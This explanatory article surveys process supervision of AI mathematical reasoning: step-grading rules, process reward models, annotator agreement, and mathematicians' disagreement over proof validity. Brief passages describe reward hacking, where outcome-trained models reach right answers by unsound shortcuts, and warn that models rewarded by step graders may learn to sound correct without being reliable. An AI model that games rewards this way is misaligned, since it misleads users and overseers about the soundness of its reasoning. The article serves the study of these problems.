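# What Counts as a Correct Step When AI Reasoning Is Graded Step by Step

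## What does process supervision ask of a reasoning step?

Process supervision is a way of training AI systems to solve problems in writing. A grader, human or automatic, marks every step of a solution. In the older method, outcome supervision, the grader marks only the final answer. Most research on both has used mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer instantly and people have argued for centuries about what makes a proof acceptable.

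A grader needs a grading standard, which is a rule, written or unwritten, for telling correct steps from incorrect ones. This rule is hard to state because good proofs leave things out, and the grader has to decide which omissions to accept.

### Solutions in steps

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On a hard problem, it usually writes out its working before it answers. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) calls this working the reasoning trace. The model that writes it is the reasoning model.

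Researchers decide by convention where one step ends and the next begins. They often split the trace at sentences or blank lines, but as Lee and Hockenmaier point out, step size then depends on the format of the text the model learned from. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the OpenAI paper behind much of the later work, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by first training their model to put each step on a new line. Other researchers split traces differently, so one grader may count as a full step what another counts as half a step.

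Suppose a model writes a ten-step solution and makes an arithmetic mistake in step 4. Under outcome supervision, a program checks the final answer against the known one and gives the whole solution one mark. Under process supervision, a grader marks steps 1 to 3 correct and step 4 incorrect. *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a 2025 textbook, compares this to a teacher pointing at line 3 and saying "Your logic broke down here".

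The graders in Lightman and colleagues' study stopped at the first incorrect step and labelled nothing after it. With that cut-off, process and outcome supervision provide the same information about a flawless solution, but for a flawed one the step labels also show where the first mistake is. This is useful because most of a model's attempts at hard problems contain an error somewhere, so knowing only that another attempt failed adds very little information.

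The extra information costs money because a person has to read the steps, whereas an answer can be checked without one. OpenAI's labelers produced about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions for the PRM800K dataset. The next section covers their labeling instructions.

### Process reward models

People cannot read every solution a model writes, so researchers use the labels to train a second model, called a process reward model (PRM). A PRM takes the problem and the solution so far and returns a number between 0 and 1 for the latest step. Researchers usually interpret this number as the probability that the step is correct. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes some PRMs that write a critique of the step before scoring it.

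To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores together:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here p₁ is the score of the first step and p_T is the score of the last. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a product of about 0.60. If one of the ten scores 0.1 instead, the product falls to about 0.06, so a single bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. The product also slightly favours short solutions, as the paper notes. Spelling out each small inference adds more factors below 1, so a fuller proof can score lower than a terse one even when the PRM scores every step highly.

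PRMs are used mainly for selection and training. In selection, the reasoning model writes many solutions to the same problem, the PRM scores them, and the user keeps the best. A PRM can also prune a search before the solutions are complete. In training, reinforcement learning adjusts the reasoning model so that output with a high reward becomes more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes a version in which the reward for each step is the logarithm of its PRM score. Over a whole solution, these rewards add up to the logarithm of the product above, so training on them pushes the reasoning model towards the same solutions that selection would have picked.

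Neither use requires anyone to judge the steps. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored steps by measuring how a model made of many sub-networks distributed its computation among them as it wrote. They then trained a PRM on those scores and used it to choose which step a model should rewrite. Their PRM matched or beat two other automatically labelled PRMs in all 30 of their tests. Evidently, a PRM can help find right answers without embodying any rule about what a correct step is.

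### The founding comparison

Lightman and colleagues tested which kind of label trains the better selector. Their reasoning model, a version of GPT-4, wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 69.6% for majority voting, which takes the most common answer. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

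These figures are out of date. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Open Proof Corpus* that reasoning models have saturated the older benchmarks that check only a final answer. The design of the comparison still matters because so many later papers cite it.

The two models' training data differed in more than the type of label. The outcome-trained model learned from a set of solutions that was ten times larger and had no overlap with the PRM's, while the PRM learned mostly from wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly. To address this, the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of label differed, using the large PRM in place of human graders. Step labels again produced better results at every training set size.

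In that smaller experiment, the researchers tried two kinds of outcome label. One was based on whether the final answer was correct, and the other on whether the large PRM accepted every step. Training on the second kind produced a noticeably better selector. They attribute this to answer-checking giving full marks to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

These results have two limits. The researchers deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the reasoning model never changed. How step grades affect a model during training is a separate question, and there is less evidence on it. Every percentage above also measures only final answers, so a solution the PRM picked counted as a success if it ended with the right number, even if a step in the middle was false.

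### The alignment argument

Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer as well as more accurate. A right answer is a proxy for good reasoning, and a model may learn during training to produce right answers in ways that nobody would approve of. Grading each step rewards the reasoning itself, so the model learns to follow a process that people endorse and can read. Safety measures often reduce performance, but here the safer method also performed better, which the researchers called a negative alignment tax. OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes the benefit as a chain of thought "endorsed by humans".

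A grader endorses a step when she finds it convincing as written. Her endorsement tracks sound reasoning only if she catches falsehoods that look right and treats missing reasons consistently. The PRM then has to predict the verdicts she would give on solutions that no person has read.

The paper's appendix has examples where that last link failed. In one, a solution counts the ways for two people to exchange balls of the same colour and gets 5, one for each colour. That is too low by a factor of two, because one of the players has two balls to choose from when he gives one back. The PRM passed the step. In another solution, the PRM passed a strangely justified step and caught only the false factorisation in the next line. The researchers selected these examples, so they don't give an error rate, but they do show that the PRM can pass a mistaken step that reads well.

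Under reinforcement learning this weakness would matter more, because the reasoning model is rewarded for any step the PRM accepts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model rewarded for plausible-looking steps "may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable". The alignment argument therefore depends on how good the grading standard is and how well people and models apply it.

### Right answers, faulty reasoning

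Grading each step wouldn't matter much if right answers nearly always came with sound reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using 146 competition problems with definite answers. Two reasoning models trained with outcome rewards, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions. Graduate students with competition experience then judged the reasoning in three rounds of review.

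The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but the judges found the reasoning sound in 39.7% of cases. About half of the 117 correct answers rested on a sound argument. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 answers were correct, but none of the arguments was sound.

One problem is to find f(2016)/2016 for a function f with f(0) = 1008, f(x+4) − f(x) ≤ 2(x+1) and f(x+12) − f(x) ≥ 6(x+5). The model assumed that f is quadratic, solved for the coefficients and got 504, which is right. A proof would apply the first inequality three times to get f(x+12) − f(x) ≤ 6(x+5). This upper bound equals the lower bound in the second inequality, so both inequalities must be equalities, which determines f(2016) without assuming that f is quadratic. The model's guess worked because every function that satisfies the conditions has the same value at 2016, but the model gave no reason to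 believe this.

Guo and colleagues found faulty reasoning in models trained on outcomes. They interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that outcome training taught the models to get answers by shortcuts. But they had no comparison model trained on step grades, so the study doesn't show that outcome training caused the faulty reasoning.

Other studies differ widely on how common the problem is. Dekoninck and colleagues had former olympiad contestants and national finalists judge the proofs behind correct answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only about 8% of its accuracy when a valid proof was also required. Just 59.5% of the answers from OpenAI's o3 contained a correct proof, though the two models reached correct answers about equally often. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 correct answers, or 6.6%, had reasoning that scored very low.

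The most recent of these studies, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions. The solutions came from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much stronger than the models in the earlier studies. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step, but the main argument failed in only two of those. The other errors were in side remarks, in abandoned or repaired attempts, or in calculations where the slip didn't affect the result.

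Better models probably explain part of the drop from a half to 2 in 154, but the subjects and the grading rules also differ. Guo and colleagues count a solution as faulty if it generalises from a few examples, even when the conclusion is true. Yeadon and colleagues count a step as an error only if it asserts something false, so a plausible but unsupported claim is not an error. Measuring how often reasoning is faulty therefore requires first defining a fault.

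### Three ways to fail, and an example

A short proof makes the options concrete. The claim is that 8 divides n² − 1 whenever n is odd.

1. Since n is odd, write n = 2k + 1 for some integer k.
2. Then n² − 1 = (2k + 1)² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1).
3. Hence 8 divides n² − 1.

A step can be false. If step 2 had been n² − 1 = 8k(k + 1), it would fail for n = 3, where k = 1, because the left side is 8 and the right side is 16. Step 3 would still follow from step 2, and the final claim would still be true, so a grader who looked only at the conclusion would miss the error.

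A step can also be true, properly justified and useless. "The product of two odd numbers is odd, so n² is odd" is correct, but it doesn't help prove divisibility by 8. Lee and Hockenmaier call this kind of usefulness utility and treat it as separate from validity. Whether a grader should mark such a step down depends on whether the grade is meant to measure correctness or progress.

A step can also be true but lack a stated reason. This is a gap, and step 3 as written has one. Step 2 shows a factor of 4, but the factor claimed in step 3 is 8. The proof omits the reason for the extra factor of 2, which is that one of the consecutive integers k and k + 1 must be even, so k(k + 1) is even.

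Step 3 is true, but that doesn't settle whether it is a correct step. Testing it on numbers will not help, because it holds for every odd number (n = 3, 5 and 7 give 8, 24 and 48). In Lee and Hockenmaier's scheme, a step with a missing step before it is still valid if a reader could eventually deduce it, but it is not coherent. They describe judgments of coherence as inherently subjective.

Published grading rules differ on this step. Yeadon and colleagues would pass it because it asserts nothing false. The rule in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) would also pass it. Under that rule, a grader flags a gap only if the proof depends on it and a competent reader could not fill it by standard methods. This proof depends on k(k + 1) being even, but any competent reader can supply that fact.

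The annotators for *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accept a claim only when the proof itself sufficiently justifies it, which counts against Step 3 but doesn't quite settle the case. The grading prompt in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) is stricter. The reasoning model is told not to skip steps, and if it skips one anyway, the grader is to assume that the model doesn't know how to derive it, so Step 3 would very likely fail.

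Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, use a verifier, a model that judges solutions. When it finds a "justification gap" in a step, it records the gap, treats the step's conclusion as true for the time being, and continues reading. They concede that a minor gap may just be a concise argument, and that their verifier sometimes reports gaps that are "not really gaps for mathematicians".

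There are reasons for both the lenient and the strict rules. A mathematician fills this gap in a second and might find the extra line tedious. But suppose two students hand in these same three lines. One saw that k(k + 1) is even and thought it too obvious to write down. The other noticed the 4, knew that the answer had to be 8, and wrote it without knowing why it followed. A grader who sees only the page has to mark step 3 without being able to tell the two students apart.

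## What do human graders' instructions count as a correct step?

Researchers who hire people to grade steps have to tell them how to grade steps like step 3 of the odd-number proof, which is true but omits its reason. Several teams have published their instructions, and they disagree about such gaps and about other things. Graders also need to know whether a true but useless step passes and how to treat steps that follow a mistake.

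### OpenAI's instructions for PRM800K

OpenAI's labelers rated each step Great, Okay or Bad, which the dataset records as +1, 0 and −1. A Great step had to be correct, verifiable, appropriate and insightful. "Correct" meant that nothing in the step was false, so one false remark made an otherwise good step Bad. "Appropriate" meant that the step fitted the ones before it, and "insightful" meant that a smart person might reasonably try it. Such a step could lead nowhere, as long as this wasn't obvious at the time, because OpenAI wanted its model to learn to recover from failed attempts.

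The "verifiable" criterion covers gaps in reasoning. A labeler was supposed to be able to confirm a step within about 30 seconds, or somewhat longer if she was rusty in that area of mathematics. She could use a calculator for simple sums and look up a theorem if a quick web search would find it. If she felt she needed pencil and paper, she had to mark the step Bad, because the writer hadn't explained it well enough. A true step with a sound argument behind it could therefore get the same label as a false one.

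This rule makes the writer responsible for explaining each step, and each labeler judges the explanation by how much effort she needs to check it. A number theorist may confirm at a glance a step that someone else has to work out on paper, so two labelers can follow the instructions faithfully and still give the same step opposite labels.

OpenAI illustrated the rules with the equation x² + x = 0. The solver first rewrites it as x(x + 1) = 0, which is Great. The solver then says that if x is not 0, we can divide by x to get x + 1 = 0. This step is also Great, since it states nothing false, or perhaps Okay, since it leaves the reader wondering about x = 0. The final step, answering x = −1, is Bad because 0 is also a solution and the solver never considered it.

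The mistake here is an omission that no line contains, so OpenAI had its labelers assign it to the line where the solver claims to be finished. A second version of the example asks for a proof, apparently that every solution is an integer. The solver finds −1, observes that it is an integer and declares the proof complete. The theorem and all the steps before the declaration are true, but the declaration is still rated Bad. If the solver adds that the remaining case, x = 0, is also an integer, every step is rated Great. The opening steps are the same in both proofs, so a labeler has no reason to mark them down.

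### The neutral label and the screening test

Lightman and colleagues describe the middle label, neutral, in two ways that don't quite match. In the body of their paper, it marks an ambiguous step, such as one that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is technically valid, and researchers can decide later whether to count such steps as positive or negative. In the appendix, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, but unlike a positive step, it doesn't make progress.

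The labelers' instructions are closer to the appendix. Their examples of Okay steps include restatements of the problem and encouragement such as "Good job!". In another example, a solver looks for the last digit of 2^10000 by working out the last digits of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The labeler should rate these steps Great at first. Although the later steps are just as true and as easy to check, the labeler should switch to Okay somewhere between the sixth and the tenth power, because the solver should have noticed the pattern by then.

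Anyone who trains a PRM on this data has to decide how to treat the zeros, and therefore whether a correct step must also be useful. OpenAI ran into this problem in the first phase of the project, when labelers rated several candidate steps at a time and the solution continued from a positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions kept adding reasonable remarks but made "frustratingly slow progress". For the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, OpenAI generated whole solutions in advance.

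Before that phase, every labeler took a 30-question screening test. OpenAI's researchers had marked the steps that one could reasonably call incorrect, and they admitted only labelers who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. This threshold measures agreement with the researchers, not agreement among the labelers. The researchers also included 10 to 20 test problems in each round of the work, removed labelers whose quality fell too far, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. OpenAI deliberately allowed some looseness, telling labelers that they didn't have to be completely systematic about borderline cases and giving them an "Unsure" option to use sparingly.

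*VersaPRM* (2025), which extends PRMs to subjects outside mathematics, uses the same four headings as PRM800K and likewise marks a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort.

### How much justification is enough?

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProcessBench*, had experts find the first error in each of 3,400 solutions, which they then used to test verifiers. They gave their annotators four kinds of error to look for:

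- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or a misapplied formula
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption
- conceptual errors, where the solver misunderstands a concept or the problem
- completeness errors, where the solver leaves out a crucial condition, constraint or necessary justification and this affects the solution's validity

The list is not exhaustive, and the researchers encouraged annotators to rely on their own expertise. There is no 30-second limit. A missing reason counts only if it was necessary and its absence affects validity, so which gaps count depends on what "validity" means. Few gaps in a proof of a true statement will count if a solution is valid whenever a competent reader could complete it, but most will if the written lines must establish the conclusion by themselves.

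Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, aimed for a stricter standard. Their 52 annotators graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Every conclusion in a correct step must follow logically from earlier correct steps. If the solver cites a theorem, the annotator checks that the theorem's assumptions hold and that the solver has stated and applied its consequence correctly. Annotators must record any error, "no matter how minor". By contrast, INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, tells graders of AI-written proofs in its guide *How to Use the Grading Tool* to treat typos and small oversights as correct.

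The Hard2Verify rules have a provision for "hand-wavy" arguments. Suppose a solver proves Case 1 and then writes that Case 2 follows by a similar argument. The annotator may not reject the step just because the solver omitted the calculation. She must check whether Case 2 meets the assumptions of the earlier argument and whether the same reasoning applies. If so, the step evidently counts as correct. An OpenAI labeler who needed pencil and paper for the same check would have marked the step Bad.

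On this point, Hard2Verify's supposedly stricter standard is more lenient toward the writer but requires more work from the grader. Its annotators took 90 minutes on average to grade a solution and 63 minutes to review one, and the longest took up to four hours. OpenAI's rule takes less work to apply because the labeler can stop as soon as a step becomes hard to check.

For missing cases, Pandit and colleagues use nearly the same convention as OpenAI. The annotator marks the conclusion incorrect if the proof as a whole overlooks a case, or the step that states an intermediate result if that result overlooks one. In their example, a solver tries to prove a claim about all real numbers by treating positive and negative numbers separately, but proves the positive case only for integers. The annotator faults the step that concludes the positive case and every later step that depends on it.

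Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, limited the length of the repair. They collected about 40,000 expert annotations to train a verifier, and told the experts not to count a step as an error if it was "flawed but tolerable", meaning that two or three sentences would easily correct it. This limit and OpenAI's can give opposite results when a step is missing an idea that takes one sentence to write down but an hour to find. An OPV annotator could read that sentence in the reference solution she was given and let the step pass. OpenAI's labelers had only the final answer, because OpenAI didn't want to bias them towards one route, so they would have had to mark the step Bad.

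Zheng and colleagues also gave their annotators reference solutions, after finding that even people with doctoral-level training hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve the problem. This probably helped them catch false steps, but it may have made them worse at noticing gaps, because someone who has just read a reason in the reference solution can easily supply it without realising that the solution being graded leaves it out.

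### How often trained graders agree

Three experts initially graded each *ProcessBench* solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth, until any three agreed. They discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed, which removed about 30% of the solutions. The problems came from four collections, ranging from primary-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad questions (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH).

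| Problem collection | Right-answer solutions that contain an error | First three experts agreed, faulty solutions | First three experts agreed, error-free solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The first three experts all agreed on fewer than half of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions. Agreeing on a faulty solution meant naming the same step, so the figure combines disputes about whether there was an error with disputes about where it was. It also excludes discarded solutions, so agreement across everything the experts graded must have been lower. Zheng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of the problems. That is plausible, since agreement falls steadily from the easiest collection to the hardest, but harder problems also need longer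 arguments, with more places to leave something out. The published figures don't separate errors that an expert missed from gaps that one expert counted as errors and another accepted.

Later papers tend to cite the first column of percentages. Seven of the 200 GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer contained an error, compared with 259 of 500 for Omni-MATH. The solutions came from Qwen and Llama models that are now well out of date, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The error rate rose with problem difficulty for every model the researchers used. The percentages include completeness errors, so experts with a different idea of a "necessary" justification would have arrived at different figures.

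Wu and colleagues had three experts grade each OPV solution, and kept a "faulty" label if at least two of them marked errors no more than two steps apart. They reasoned that some errors spread over several steps. A verifier trained on these labels can therefore learn that a step is wrong even though only one of the three experts marked it.

### Does a correct step have to be useful?

For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert particular kinds of errors into fully correct solutions from PRM800K to see which ones verifiers would catch. One kind is redundancy, a step that could be deleted without harming the solution. Another is circular logic, where the reasoning loops back to an earlier step. A third is a missing prerequisite, where the solution omits a critical premise or condition, leaving a logical gap.

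The researchers accept that redundant steps do not affect correctness, but penalise them for wasting computation and making the main argument harder to see. OpenAI's labelers would have rated the same steps Okay, so a restatement can be neutral in PRM800K and an error in a benchmark built from it. The *ProcessBench* and Hard2Verify criteria do not mention usefulness.

Song and colleagues treat circularity as a form of redundancy, which understates the problem. A circular proof is usually criticized for assuming what it is supposed to prove. Suppose a solver writes "n² − 1 is a multiple of 8, so n² = 8m + 1 for some m, so n² − 1 = 8m, which is a multiple of 8". Every line after the first follows from the one before, so a grader who checks only that connection will find nothing wrong with the ending. The fault is in the first line, which the solver needed to prove.

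People who took the PRMBench test scored 83.8 out of 100 on its combined measure. They did slightly worse on redundancy (80.2), missing prerequisites (81.6) and circularity (81.7) than on steps that contradicted each other (85.0). Some of the shortfall may come from flaws in the test, because five volunteers who checked a tenth of the cases judged only a little over 92% of GPT-4o's changes to be correct and reasonable.

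### After the first mistake

One of the *ProcessBench* solutions shows why graders need a rule for what follows an error. The problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A Qwen model answered in five steps, shortened here:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. So cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Since cos θ = cos(180° − θ), cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is even, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
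5. So n = 28.

Step 3 is false, because cos(180° − θ) is −cos θ. The right answer is 152. But step 4 is true regardless of step 3, and step 5 would be a reasonable conclusion if step 3 were right.

School examiners often use a convention called error carried forward, under which a student loses marks for the original mistake but not for valid work that builds on it. They would fault only step 3. Pandit and colleagues explicitly reject this convention. In their example, a solver writes 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. The annotator marks both steps incorrect, even though the second addition is valid. Under their rule, step 5 is incorrect, and step 4 probably is too, since it continues a calculation that has already gone wrong.

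*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, uses an intermediate rule, under which a later step is wrong only if it adopts the earlier error as a "load-bearing premise". Step 4 passes because it doesn't need step 3 to be true, but step 5 fails. *BioPRM* (2026), which concerns laboratory protocols, also allows a step to be labeled correct after an incorrect one.

Zheng and colleagues, Lightman and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by not asking graders to judge steps after the first error. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) explains that after a wrong step, a solver can follow the right procedure and get wrong numbers, or follow a wrong procedure and get the right ones. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls the correctness of such steps ill-defined and instead labels whether the solution so far contains an error. The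 cosine solution is then error-free up to step 2 and contains an error from step 3 onwards, so nobody has to judge step 4 separately.

When a step's only fault is that it relies on an earlier incorrect step, graders can be told to mark it correct or incorrect. This choice affects the number of incorrect steps, but not the location of the first error or the verdict on the whole solution, which is wrong if any step is wrong. Annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 Hard2Verify steps (42%) incorrect, including steps whose only fault was relying on an earlier one, so this rate can't be compared with one from a dataset that counts such steps as correct.

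Even the first error can be hard to locate. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a mistaken step may look fine given the steps before it, and that the mistake may show only when a later step uses it. A verifier that reads forwards and stops at the first suspicious step will then mark the wrong one. They propose checking each step twice, as a conclusion from earlier steps and as a premise for later ones. This helps with false steps that look plausible, but it works less well for omissions. In OpenAI's x² + x = 0 example, one could trace the error to the division by x, but that step was harmless until the solver failed to return to the case x = 0.

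### Mistakes that the solver corrects

Reasoning models often write something false and then fix it. Wu and colleagues prompt their verifier to count a step as correct if a later step revises it accurately. If the solver revises it several times, only the last revision matters. A solution with several approaches also passes if its final conclusions are right and at least one approach is sound.

These rules are for the model and aren't in the human experts' protocol. The experts, whose labels trained the verifier, needed them less because they graded summaries written by another model, which had already removed abandoned attempts and assumptions that the solver later overturned.

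A grading prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) takes the opposite approach. The grader receives a step and the reasoning that followed it, and must label the step incorrect if the later reasoning had to correct a flaw in it. *AudioProcessBench* also labels the original mistake as an error, but marks the step that retracts it as correct.

The two approaches suit different purposes. A slip that the solver has fixed doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to trust a finished solution, but it does to someone checking which sentences are true. Under OpenAI's instructions, a step that pointed out a previously unnoticed mistake could be rated Great. In the main phase of the project, however, the task ended at the first Bad step, so labelers rarely had a recovery to reward.

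### Where one step ends and the next begins

Zheng and colleagues found that splitting the *ProcessBench* solutions at blank lines gave very uneven steps. Some solutions became many short fragments, and others became long paragraphs with several inferences each. They deleted all the line breaks and had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert new ones. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the researchers removed those whose final answers had changed. Pandit and colleagues had each reasoning model mark its own steps as it wrote, then dropped solutions with only a few long, dense steps.

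Simple rules for dividing solutions into steps can fail for reasons unrelated to the reasoning. For *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a study of whether a model's uncertainty from step to step predicts its accuracy, the researchers told models to put each step on its own line, but their program looked for blank lines. It therefore treated a solution that followed the instruction exactly as a single step. Across four models, between 0% and 14% of solutions were excluded because of the dividing rule. In their survey of PRMs (a separate work from *ProcessBench*), Zheng and colleagues warn that PRMs sometimes penalise valid reasoning because a step boundary falls at an awkward point.

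Step size also affects how a step is graded. Under OpenAI's instructions, a single false remark makes a step Bad, and a long step is more likely to contain one. It is also more likely to take over 30 seconds to check. If steps 2 and 3 of the odd-number proof had been on the same line, a grader who objected to the gap would have had to reject the algebra too.

Rewriting a solution before grading it can also change whether it has logical gaps. Wu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to turn long reasoning into an orderly series of steps. The prompt asked for a solution with no logical gaps but forbade adding information missing from the original, and the model can't follow both instructions when the original has a gap. Summaries can create gaps too. In a separate test, the researchers ran their verifier on summaries that the reasoning models had written themselves, and experts reviewed 50 of the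 solutions it had flagged. Two were correct solutions whose summaries had left out part of the logic.

### The odd-number proof under each set of rules

The proof wrote n as 2k + 1, showed that n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1), and concluded that 8 divides n² − 1 without mentioning that k(k + 1) is even. The table gives the likely verdict on that conclusion and on the remark that n² is odd, which is true but does not help the proof.

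| Rules | "Hence 8 divides n² − 1" | "n² is odd" |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Great, unless the labeler needs paper to check it | Okay |
| *ProcessBench* | Probably correct | Correct |
| Hard2Verify | Could go either way | Correct |
| OPV (human protocol) | Correct | Correct |
| PRMBench | Probably an error | Error |

OPV's protocol gives the clearest answer on the gap, because one sentence repairs it. Most of OpenAI's labelers would presumably have seen within 30 seconds that one of two consecutive integers is even. A *ProcessBench* annotator has to decide whether the missing reason affects validity, and would probably say no because the conclusion is true and the repair is easy. The step fits PRMBench's definition of a missing prerequisite well if the evenness of k(k + 1) is a critical premise, and the proof does fail without it.

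Hard2Verify's instructions are the hardest to apply to this step. Its annotators accept a conclusion that is logically deducible from earlier steps, and this one is. But they also reject an "unfounded logical leap", and going from a visible factor of 4 to a claimed factor of 8 looks like one. Whether the step passes depends on whether the solver must show the deduction or can leave it to the reader.

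Suppose the solver does give a reason, but a bad one: "n² − 1 is divisible by 4 and also by 2, so it is divisible by 8." This inference is invalid, since 12 is divisible by 4 and by 2 but not by 8. An OpenAI labeler would mark the step Bad. It also counts as a logical error on the *ProcessBench* list and as an incorrect step under Hard2Verify's rules. Only an OPV annotator might accept it, because the correct reason takes just one sentence to give. Under OpenAI's instructions, and probably under those for *ProcessBench*, a solver who doesn't know why the step is true gets a better grade by leaving the reason out than by guessing.

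## How often do mathematicians disagree about whether a proof is valid?

In *ProcessBench*, the first three experts to read each solution agreed on fewer than half of the faulty solutions from the hardest collection. Research mathematicians should find it easier to agree about a short undergraduate proof, and several writers have assumed that they nearly always agree. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos quote some of these claims in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*. Selden and Selden, for example, who work on mathematics education and have published research mathematics, wrote that mathematicians don't describe an argument as a proof "for Smith and possibly not for Jones".

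Selden and Selden had also written about two short arguments in elementary number theory: "the real thing", which they considered transparently valid, and "the gap", which they considered invalid. Weber and, separately, Inglis and Alcock later showed both arguments to a total of 20 mathematicians. Only 14 accepted "the real thing", and only 12 rejected "the gap".

Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, watched eight mathematicians read proposed proofs. Besides checking whether each line followed from the last, they sometimes tried examples or constructed a rigorous proof of their own. A reader who has worked out a missing part herself may give the written proof credit for it, while another reader only notices that it is missing.

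### One calculus argument, 109 judges

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The argument concluded that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant, which is a textbook fact. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says?*, a review of how far mathematicians agree about their own practice, report that 29 (27%) judged the argument valid and 80 (73%) judged it invalid.

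They describe the argument as a series of substitutions and limits. The usual rule for integrating powers shows where an argument of this kind is delicate. For any k other than −1, and for positive x,

∫₁ˣ tᵏ dt = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1)

At k = −1 the right side becomes 0/0, so the rule gives no value. But as k approaches −1, the right side approaches ln x. The left side approaches the integral of 1/t, which completes the proof, provided that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit. That equality fails for some families of functions, so a strict reader will want a reason for it here. It holds because tᵏ converges uniformly to 1/t between 1 and x, and a standard theorem covers that case. A solver who swaps the limit and the integral without comment has made a true claim without justifying it, much like step 3 of the odd-number proof, although this gap takes more training to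 fill.

Most of the mathematicians in the experiment rejected the argument, but they gave three different reasons. They didn't all name the same fault even though the exchange of limit and integral is the obvious step to object to.

Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Those who rejected it were more confident in their verdict than those who accepted it, perhaps because they could point to a particular fault. Inglis and colleagues also showed those who accepted the argument a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most didn't change their minds, which suggests they hadn't accepted it just because they had overlooked something.

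Inglis and colleagues concluded that contemporary mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity. Hanna and Larvor think this goes too far. They note that nobody knows how carefully the participants read, and that quick readers tend to find an argument sound when they already believe its conclusion. They also suggest that those who accepted the argument may have meant "in my hands, this is the recipe for a valid argument". All 109 participants might then accept the same definition of validity and disagree only about whether this argument meets it. In *Mathematical proof* (2016), the abstract of a seminar talk, the philosopher Marcus Giaquinto denies that the data support the conclusion that proof has no objective standard, though he thinks they expose a major weakness in the case for near-universal agreement.

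Hasty reading could explain many of the 29 acceptances, but it explains less well why most of the 29 kept their verdict after seeing an objection. They may have been defending their first answer, or they may have thought that the objection was correct but the proof was still good enough.

### Five arguments, 94 judges

Six years later, a similar experiment found much more agreement. *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. Two were typical textbook proofs, one relied on a picture, one relied on a computer, and one offered only empirical evidence.

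*What do mathematicians mean by proof?* (Davies, Alcock and Jones, 2019) reports that over 98% of the mathematicians agreed on each of three of the five arguments, accepting the two textbook proofs and rejecting the empirical argument. They disagreed about the other two, with 62% accepting the computer-assisted proof and 39% the visual one. The participants considered both of these atypical, knew that many colleagues would disagree with them, and said their own verdicts depended on context.

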